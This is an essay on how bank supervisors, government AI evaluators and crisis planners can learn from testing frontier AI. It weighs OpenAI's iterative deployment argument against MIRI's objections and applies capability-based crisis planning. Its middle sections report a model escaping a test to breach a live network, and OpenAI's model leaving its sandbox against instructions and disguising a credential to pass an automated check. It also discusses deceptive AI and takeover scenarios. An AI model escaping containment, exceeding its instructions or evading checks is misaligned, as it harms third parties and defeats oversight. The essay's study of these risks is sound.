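Experiments can also show an institution that a routine it has relied on for years no longer works. Open-source projects often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. The risk was tolerable when turning a fix into an attack took an expert's time. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox fixes and got working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. A software maker that learns this has good reason to get fixes to users sooner after publishing the code.

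Epoch AI used a model that anyone could download, so even an institution with no special access could run such an experiment. The bank supervisor could give ten banks the same list of flaws and see how many they had repaired after a month. It might find that writing the repairs takes days but getting permission to install them takes weeks, which it could not have learned by reading about a model.

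### What a public evaluator can do for others

Few institutions can test frontier models properly on their own, so some governments have set up bodies to do it. AISI and CAISI get access to unreleased models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered access before and after release, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The UK government says the purpose is to find and fix weaknesses before people use the systems widely, which also benefits the developers.

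Evaluators don't need permission to test an open-weight model after its release, and they can sometimes report results before then. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights.

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), AISI tests AI models for hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Its comparison of open and closed models gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. These ranged from tasks a data analyst with little knowledge of security could do to tasks that required ten years' experience. AISI also tests longer attacks on simulated networks such as The Last Ones.

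An evaluator that tests models across fields can serve several agencies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models first completed expert-level hacking tasks in 2025 and that they now outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work. The hacking result matters to a bank supervisor, while the laboratory result matters more to a health ministry.

The Zero Energy test shows how the findings reach other organisations. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of the simulated network, as Help Net Security reported, and issued its own advice when AISI published the result. It told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, take old systems offline if nobody could patch or monitor them, and be able to isolate a damaged system while keeping critical services running. The centre's deputy technology chief acknowledged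 that only the urgency was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

An organisation that had already followed the standard advice thus learned little from the test about what to do. The test was mainly useful for showing organisations that hadn't followed it that they had less time than they thought. A supervisor can also point to such a result when a bank complains that an expensive repair order is speculative.

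Other agencies still have to work out what the results mean for them. For example, Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations depend on. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in June 2026 financial regulators were still seeking more information about frontier AI. A general evaluator will probably never test a particular bank's payment system, so the supervisor needs its own testers.

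### Do organisations that experiment get better results?

Most of the evidence on organisations that only use AI is about how useful a tool is, with little on the value of getting it early. Mosk cites field experiments by Cui and colleagues with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by about a quarter.

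Such gains shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Mosk, following their work, attributes this to a human bottleneck between writing code and shipping it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise.

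None of these studies compares early with late adopters. If half of a company's staff get a tool and the other half wait, researchers can measure the benefit of the tool. To measure the benefit of starting early, they would also have to give the tool to the second group and check a year later whether the first group was still ahead.

Mosk's own study comes closest, because Anthropic, not the firms, decided who got early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The gain was much smaller, about 40%, when measured against large firms outside China, according to a post quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. That is still a substantial benefit from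 a head start, but it doesn't show whether the early firms will stay ahead once the others have an equally good model.

### What early engagement costs

The next model can make much of the work obsolete. How much this matters depends on the share of the work that survives. If a project is worth one unit with the current model, and a fraction f of its value carries over to each new one, its total value is

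1 + f + f² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f).

If a project yields one unit of value with the first model, its total value over successive models is two units when half the value carries over from each model to the next, and ten when nine-tenths does. An institution should therefore put its effort into things that outlast a model, such as test networks, records of how long repairs take, and contacts at the developers.

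Institutions that wait can also pay less for AI. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A university that wants help with routine paperwork could reasonably wait for a saving like that. The bank supervisor has less reason to wait, because attackers will get the cheaper model too.

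Early access also leaves an institution dependent on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing and did not include independent security researchers. A developer could also refuse to give an evaluator its next model, or supply an unfinished version. A law could guarantee access, and agreements with several developers would reduce dependence on any one. An institution with neither would see new abilities some months late, but it could practise with open-weight models, which many attackers will also use.

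An evaluator that needs access to a company's next model has a reason not to offend the company, and the evaluator's staff may hope to work there. This can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Publishing results helps, but some results are a poor test of independence. OpenAI probably lost few customers when AISI reported that its models were exceptionally good at hacking, and American developers have no reason to resent a finding that Chinese models trail theirs. A published finding that delayed a profitable release would be more reassuring. Keeping the evaluator separate from the regulator should also help. Avoiding developers would not solve the problem, because an agency with no testers of its own has to rely on what the companies tell it.

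Finally, the tests themselves can do harm. Several evaluations in 2026 reached real systems. In the July case described in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Anthropic afterwards halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause of some of its training.

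A supervisor that tries a publicly available model on a copy of banking software runs a smaller risk than a developer testing its strongest unreleased system. It still has to make sure the copy isn't connected to a real bank, and it should have a person check this rather than rely on the model.

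## Do lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones?

The case for early engagement assumes that some of what an institution learns from this year's models will still be true of next year's. AI developers make the same assumption when they test safeguards on current models. OpenAI has publicly defended this assumption, and many of the objections to its argument apply equally to a bank supervisor's experiments with AI.

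### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is about the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do mental work as well as people can. *Alignment* means getting an AI to act as people intend. The argument has four premises:

1. If AGI came in a single leap, developers could only practise for the decisive moment. They would have to treat today's systems with far more caution than those systems seem to need.
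2. AGI will not come in a leap. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
3. When progress is continuous, each system resembles the next closely enough for lessons to carry over.
4. Real use teaches developers things that laboratory tests miss.

OpenAI concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore practises *iterative deployment*, releasing successive models and applying what it learns from each to the next. OpenAI's text only implies the third premise, but the conclusion needs it, and most of the dispute is about it.

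Iterative deployment is also supposed to help everyone else. In an earlier statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives policymakers and institutions time to understand and regulate AI while the stakes are fairly low. It also hoped that using weaker systems first would leave fewer situations in which people have only one chance to get things right.

OpenAI qualifies the argument by describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

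Iterative deployment works best when developers release models often and change little each time, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be so similar. Outsiders also don't see the versions a company uses only internally, so progress that looked continuous at OpenAI could look like a jump to a bank supervisor.

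### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI illustrates its old way of thinking with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It had four versions but at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the first.

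*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model to the risk of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four outside research groups. It found some talk of misuse but hardly any practical steps towards it, though it admitted that it could not easily observe skilled groups such as those working for states.

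OpenAI now attributes this caution to its earlier belief that AGI would come in a leap. Miles Brundage, who took part in the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disagrees. Nolan reports him saying that none of the caution depended on that belief and that the release foreshadowed iterative deployment. The 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues supports him. They wrote that they used findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones, which is close to a definition of iterative deployment. Brundage co-wrote the report, but did so more than five years before the dispute.

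Brundage's larger worry was that if people remember the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a later model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

If a model turns out to be harmless, that doesn't show that caution about releasing it was a mistake, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, where he argues that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still switch it off.

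OpenAI does not demand proof of danger, since it says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised and that it starts work on some safeguards long before release. But it leaves the hard decisions to a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, so the argument from continuity doesn't settle how much evidence should be enough to stop a release.

GPT-2 is also an easy case for carrying lessons over, because OpenAI already had all four versions and each was only two or three times the size of the one before. Even so, OpenAI did not fully control the pace of release. Students copied the model, and one group published a similar version. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

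### What has to be continuous?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a reply by one of its researchers. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous if new results fit the trend in past data. Yet OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the 1500s. People might predict such a change perfectly and still be unable to cope with it.

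The reply also questions whether anyone has shown that the plan will work. OpenAI hopes that more intelligent AI will help to align AI far more capable than people, though it concedes that this is "not yet proven". MIRI's author objects that an AI able to solve the problem might already be able to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are. On this view, if a company builds something it thinks could kill everyone, the company, not its critics, bears the burden of proof.

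In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) answer the first of these objections with a more exact assumption, which they call *approximate continuity*. They assume that general AI abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. This doesn't limit how fast abilities improve over time. If AI systems took over much of the research, progress could become extremely fast without violating the assumption, because research effort would have grown as well.

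Researchers who expect AI to improve without frequent large jumps have reasonable evidence. When many people are working to improve a technology, a breakthrough on one part of the problem usually has a limited effect because other parts still hold back the whole. Average scores across many AI tests are also fairly predictable. One study they cite predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using only a twentieth of the computing power that went into that model. Individual tasks are less predictable, but these researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. The two they describe each involved roughly ten times more computing power or more.

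Shah and colleagues can also accept a sudden gain if the model does not go straight from failing at a task to doing it reliably, such gains are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and the gain affects only a narrow ability. When a model improves at one thing, its other weaknesses will probably still limit the harm it can do.

Advances in AI hacking in 2026 made these conditions harder to meet. For example, OpenAI's models went from never capturing AISI's Zero Energy network to capturing it in every completed run. A gain that is narrow by the standards of AI research can still cause serious trouble for banks, because so much of their work depends on software.

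Approximate continuity does not remove the need for foresight either. Shah and colleagues say it justifies extrapolating from trends instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful AI at any moment. Developers still have to extrapolate the right trends, and they need time to act on the results.

In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), the podcaster Daniel Filan asked Albanie, a co-author of the paper, how people could run experiments and build new safeguards if important advances came every few days. Albanie replied that developers would have to reassess the risks more often and that AI would have to do much of the safety work. He said developers would have to stop if they could not make a convincing case that the next stage was safe.

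This is a good answer for a developer that is willing to stop, but it is less useful to anyone who has to adapt to the developer's pace. Suppose that research effort doubles over twelve months and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The second doubling ends in month 18 and the third in month 21. If the supervisor tests models in month 12 and orders nine months of repairs, the banks finish in month 21, when research effort is four times what it was during the tests. The repairs would be out of date even if progress were perfectly continuous in DeepMind's sense.

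### Failures that allow no second attempt

People can learn from experience only if they survive their mistakes and can correct them. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they won't have that chance with sufficiently powerful AI. He says developers will eventually run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems first, but they would not survive to learn from that system's failure. Their methods must therefore work on the first system this dangerous, even though developers will have tested them only on weaker ones.

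Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not appear until late. For example, an AI might behave well to deceive its developers about its real goals, and developers have little chance to observe this in systems too weak to do it. If deception first appears at a typical point for such problems, about half of the others will appear only after it has started. By then, good test results are much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

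Researchers could try to produce the problems early in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

This objection applies even without a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "Before" for the period when developers can still learn from failure and "After" for the period when they can't. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that developers can run tests Before, but argues that the case that matters will be different. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that even if the transition is smooth, lessons from Before still need to carry over to After.

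Suppose a safeguard that works on one model has a 90% chance of working on the next. It then has a 59% chance of lasting through five new models and a 35% chance of lasting through ten. If developers can repair the safeguard whenever it breaks, they only need it to work on the next model, but if the first failure is fatal, it has to work on every model in the sequence.

People can learn about the causes of a catastrophe before one happens. Shah and colleagues prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence that models can cause them. They also plan a second line of defence, with monitoring and limits on access, in case the model is misaligned. A disaster would then happen only if several protections failed. This is less reassuring if one very capable system could defeat all of them, as MIRI's author fears.

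More time with nearly dangerous systems should also improve the odds of avoiding an AI takeover. In a discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter judged that three years of work on near-human AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. That is a personal estimate, but such a period would plausibly help, even though the step to dangerous systems would still lie ahead.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because, in the reviewer's judgment, it depends on questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman systems.

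Yudkowsky seems right that tests on safe systems can't fully confirm that a safeguard will work on a dangerous one. But that leaves open how likely the safeguard is to fail, and most of a bank supervisor's problems allow a second attempt. If criminals break into one bank, the others can learn from it. The supervisor has more reason to fear an attack that disables the whole payment system at once, and it should not rely on learning as it goes to handle one.

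### A test of the argument in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is an account of learning about a model by using it, and it bears on the company's own argument. The model can work alone on a difficult problem for very long periods, and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model and soon saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

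Earlier models usually stopped at the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out so it could post a result on a public website, although its instructions were to post only on an internal chat service. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past an automated check. Many of OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable actions could still lead to something no user would have approved.

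OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can interrupt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

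This supports OpenAI's claim that developers learn things from use that they don't learn from tests. The company had built its evaluations for shorter tasks, so running more of them would probably not have revealed the problem. Limited use revealed it while OpenAI could still interrupt the work, and the failures led to better tests. The episode also fits Mowshowitz's condition for iterative deployment, that developers must use it partly to work out when to stop. He adds that developers can reasonably move faster with a closed model than with an open one, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

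But the same episode is also a reason not to rely on lessons from earlier models. Anyone who trusted the sandbox because models had stayed inside it was partly relying on the models to give up. The new model was more persistent, which was enough to make that past experience misleading. Persistence may even have increased gradually. A safeguard can fail suddenly when an ability improves slowly, just as a flood wall fails when slowly rising water passes the top.

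OpenAI was also fortunate that the model's intent to get past the automated check was explicit in its comments and recorded reasoning. If the model had hidden this intent, OpenAI would have learned less, or learned it later. Such concealment would be a small-scale version of the deception Yudkowsky worries about.

OpenAI also could not fully undo what had happened. It quickly withdrew the result the model had published, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was a faster way to train a small language model, so there was no obvious harm, but a leaked attack on banking software would have been just as hard to take back.

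All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and a small number of replays can't show how the safeguards would perform against a stronger model. OpenAI paused some of its work again in August and September after further incidents, so the July repairs did not end the problem.

### Which lessons are likely to last

These cases suggest that lessons about an institution's own people and procedures will usually outlast lessons about what an AI cannot do. This is an inference from a few examples, not a research finding. A bank supervisor might sort its lessons as follows.

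| Lesson | What it depends on | After a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about a dangerous finding, and who can act on it | The supervisor's reporting lines | Likely to survive |
| How long banks take to install a repair | The banks' systems and approval rules | Likely to survive |
| How to run a test and when to doubt the score | The skill of the staff | Likely to survive, with practice |
| A model below a certain score cannot break into a bank | A link between one test and real attacks | Likely to expire |
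| A particular sandbox or filter is safe to rely on | The weaknesses of the models that staff tried it on | Likely to expire |

Even the lasting lessons need to be applied with care. If banks took nine months to install repairs last year, they will probably be about as slow after a jump unless somebody changes their procedures, but any conclusion that nine months is fast enough can't be carried over. Staff who know how to test a model will still be useful, though they may have to replace every test they have written.

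A threshold can also become outdated without a new model. Shah and colleagues warn that somebody could find a technique that makes released models much more capable, in which case the supervisor would have to retest models it has already cleared.

The supervisor can prepare for this by recording, next to each safeguard, the model weakness it relies on. If a sandbox seemed secure because earlier models stopped trying after a few minutes, the staff should first check how long the new model keeps trying.

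## How can an institution plan for a jump it cannot forecast?

A supervisor that doesn't know what next year's model will do can still decide who may take a payment service offline and who will pay for repairs. But it can't plan for every emergency, so it first has to choose which ones to plan for.

### Why ranking risks breaks down

Government planners usually estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for the risks that score highest on both.

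Suppose a flood has a 10% chance each year of costing a region's banks £200 million, an expected loss of £20 million a year. Suppose also that an AI-enabled attack on the payment system would cost £5 billion. The attack has the higher expected loss if its annual probability is above 0.4%. At 1%, its expected loss is £50 million a year, and at 0.1% it is £5 million. Planners can estimate the flood's probability from decades of records, but they have nothing from which to judge whether the attack's is above or below 0.4%.

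In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this approach "predict-then-act" and argue that it works poorly for AI. Expert estimates of when AI will reach important milestones differ by orders of magnitude. This is *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Even the likeliest scenario will probably not arrive as planners described it, so a measure that helps only in that scenario is a poor choice. They cite the UK's influenza plan, which did not fit COVID-19.

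Planners facing deep uncertainty can look for measures that would work reasonably well in many futures. They still have to judge which futures are worth considering, but they don't have to rank them by likelihood.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* is one way to find such measures. Mengesha and colleagues draw on its principles and cite a 2003 RAND report by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. In outline, a bank supervisor would use it as follows:

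1. Agree with the banks and other affected people on a goal, such as restoring payments within two days. List the measures that might achieve it and the facts nobody knows, such as how soon attackers will get a new model.
2. Combine the unknowns into many possible futures, without deciding how likely each one is.
3. Estimate how well each measure would work in each future, using a computer model where a good one exists.
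4. Look for the conditions in which a promising measure fails.
5. Change the measure, or add another to cover the failure, and test again.
6. Compare what is left by cost and by worst result, then choose. Agree on signposts, meaning observable changes that would reopen the decision.

For example, a plan to repair all the banks' software in nine months works if attackers take a year to get the new model but fails if they take four months. The supervisor might therefore add a power to cut a damaged bank off from the payment network. It could also delay the more expensive parts of the plan until a signpost appears, since keeping a choice open has some value (*option value*).

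The supervisor still needs to judge probabilities, but only well enough to tell whether they exceed a threshold. Suppose that the power to isolate a bank costs £5 million to set up and would save £500 million if repairs came too late. It pays for itself if the chance of that is above 1%. Experts who can't agree on whether the chance is 5% or 50% can still agree that it is above 1%.

A robust plan usually costs something. If the repairs finish in time, the supervisor will have spent £5 million on a power it never used. A planner with a reliable forecast would do better to follow it.

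### From scenarios to response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues apply these principles to governments facing an AI crisis. Their method produces a list of *response capabilities*, things an institution can do in a crisis, such as shutting down a service. They think it is easier to work out what a government would need to do in a given crisis than how likely that crisis is.

They start with four classes of threat: loss of human control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers.

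| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many people have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Power concentration | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Do few or many people have the AI? |
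| Cyber | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Do few or many people have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations per class, which forces planners to consider cases they might otherwise skip. One combination in the cyber class is an unintended attack by an AI that few people have and that acts without human approval. A planner writing a scenario for that combination in 2025 could have described something close to the escape of July 2026, when a model under test broke into another organisation's live network.

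When several scenarios fit the same combination, the researchers keep the most severe one. Eight scenarios for each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

Next, they write each response capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means a government can cut off a model people are already using. They list 65 pairs and don't claim the list is complete.

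The raters then judge each capability against each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

They also rate the capability on two three-point scales. *Effectiveness* is negligible (1), partial (2) or major (3), where a major effect changes the course of the crisis. *Externalities*, the harm done by the measure itself, are low (1), significant (2) or severe (3). Externalities are severe if the harm lasts for years after the government withdraws the measure, or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

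Raters write down their reasons before giving scores. They also decide when in the scenario the government acts, because shutting down a service on the first day may do much more good than shutting it down on the tenth. They choose the earliest point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. For the deployable gate, they give the government until delay would make the measure less effective or more harmful. The gate is therefore much the same test as comparing warning time with lead time for an institution that has prepared nothing.

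A decision rule then turns the ratings into priorities. A government might choose one of these:

- *No-regret*: count the scenarios in which the capability applies, has at least a partial effect and does no severe harm.
- *Decisive-only*: count only those in which it has a major effect, again without severe harm.
- *Do-no-harm*: count those in which it has at least a partial effect and costs only money and effort.
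- *Load-bearing*: count those in which it has at least a partial effect and nothing could replace it.
- *Worst-case*: apply the load-bearing rule to the most severe scenarios only.

### A small example

Suppose a bank supervisor is considering three response capabilities. It could coordinate the banks through a standing emergency group, isolate a bank from the payment network, or restore customer records from protected copies. It tests them against four invented scenarios:

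- criminals attack many banks through a shared supplier;
- an AI escapes from a test into one bank's network;
- a bank's own AI agent makes thousands of unauthorised payments;
- AI-generated rumours start a run on a healthy bank.

In the table, the first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is externalities. A dash means the capability does not apply.

| Capability | Supplier attack | Escaped AI | Faulty agent | False rumours |
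|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate × banks | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Isolate × bank | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | – |
| Restore × records | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | – |

Under the no-regret rule, coordination passes in four scenarios, restoring records in three and isolation in two, so the supervisor would start with the emergency group. Isolation fails in the supplier attack because the supervisor would have to cut off many banks at once, which would leave millions of customers unable to pay for anything.

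Under the decisive-only rule, the ranking reverses. Isolation qualifies in two scenarios, restoring records in one, and coordination in none. An emergency group helps a little in every crisis but doesn't stop any of them by itself.

The supervisor gave no probabilities, but its choice of scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose its staff, who worry most about suppliers, write two more versions of the supplier attack and give them the same ratings as the original. Restoring records now passes the decisive-only rule in three of six scenarios and isolation still passes in two, so restoring records comes first, even though nothing about the banks or the AI has changed.

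Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If planners don't weight the scenarios, the mix of scenarios determines how much weight each threat gets. They cite the American emergency agency FEMA, whose list of capabilities was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism. Choosing the axes in advance makes this bias easier for others to see and challenge, though it doesn't remove it.

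### What the pilot found

The researchers have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, before running out of working hours. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, with up to five ratings in each. They also tried using language models to assign scores, but say these scores must be checked against expert judgment before anyone relies on them.

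Coordination measures did best under most of the decision rules, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

The researchers suggest that if this pattern holds, a government could start work before deciding how much risk to accept. However, the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them overlap. A partial effect is enough under four of the five, which favors measures that help a little in many situations. The fifth requires a major effect, and it gives a different answer.

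There is still a good case for starting with coordination, because it takes few resources and so needs little evidence to justify it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts a government already has with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, with some needing up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities and allowing no substitute for any of the 12. If each of the 12 had a 95% chance of working, and their failures were independent, all 12 would work only about 54% of the time. So it is dangerous for a government to feel safe because it has most of the capabilities. But the raters had to guess which capabilities were indispensable, and in a real crisis a missing one might weaken the response without making it fail.

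The pilot also suggests that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. This difference is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber security centres but have never had to shut down an AI that was resisting them.

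The researchers say they don't hold these results strongly, and they are right not to, because they rated a generally competent government. Any real government would have to check its own powers and staff. Their method also doesn't specify when to act. *If-then commitments*, which are promises to take a stated measure once a model crosses a stated threshold, are meant to settle that.

### How far the UK plans this way

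The UK uses both kinds of planning. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment is closer to ranking. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a lead department owns each risk and estimates its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years. The department also writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of that risk, and outside experts review the result. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the assessment.

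This process can miss a new danger that is too distant or seems too unlikely to include. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away (the Cabinet Office gives a longer period) and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring each year. The process can also miss a danger that takes a form the chosen worst case didn't cover. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to make changes from 2027.

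A hospital or bank that planned from the UK Government's public risk register would have found little about loss of control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in February, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. Such risks belong in the Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them and is separate from the register of acute emergencies. Jarvis added that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, so officials have thought about such events.

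The National Capabilities Assessment comes closer to what Mengesha and colleagues propose. Officials use it to examine 23 response capabilities across government, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged their conclusions for the first time. But officials test those capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios the government already uses for planning. If nobody has written a scenario in which an AI escapes human control, officials can't use the assessment to learn whether the government could contain one.

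The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers a much wider range of futures and deliberately gives no likelihoods. It varies six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who has access to it and how well countries cooperate, to produce five scenarios. AI progress slows in two, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one.

Policymakers can use these worlds to test a plan. Suppose a bank supervisor relies on AI developers to keep dangerous models away from criminals. That might work in "Augmented Growth", where international standards keep systems mostly secure. It would probably fail in "Open Frontier", where general progress is slower but AI is widely distributed and security measures struggle to contain the harm. The supervisor would learn that it needs a second defence.

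The office chose its original 2023 set partly by expert vote. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones and produced a shortlist of 13, from which experts chose the five they considered most diverse and informative. This keeps the number manageable, but it can also exclude unusual combinations that nobody thought worth choosing.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their crisis scenarios with the five worlds and found that every scenario fits at least two worlds. They take this as evidence that the resulting plans hold up under the government's own view of the future. But only about 14% of the scenarios fit "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected. A government that thought Slow Burn likely could reasonably object to paying for the whole list.

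The worlds also don't cover what to do when a crisis begins, which the UK has begun to work on. In an October 2026 statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, AISI will work on it with the digital department and the National Cyber Security Centre, though many details were still undecided.

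Mengesha and colleagues complained that no body was responsible for working out what all departments together would need to do in AI crises. The Prime Minister has since announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee is senior enough to do that job, but its announced purpose, to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely, is much broader.

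### The case for planning now

*Planning and Preparedness*, from the American research organisation RAND, concludes that the tools and plans for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives". RAND's researchers are also looking for "no regret" investments that would benefit societies even if the new risk never appeared.

RAND's test is stricter than the no-regret rule of Mengesha and colleagues, because their scenarios are all crises. A power to shut down a data centre might pass their rule and still be a waste of money if no crisis came. Fixing software flaws faster also passes RAND's test, because ordinary criminals exploit old flaws too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

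RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) also urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their strategy, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call for a European preparedness plan because AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Such a wide range is little use for scheduling a response, but it is a good reason to begin with measures that take years to build.

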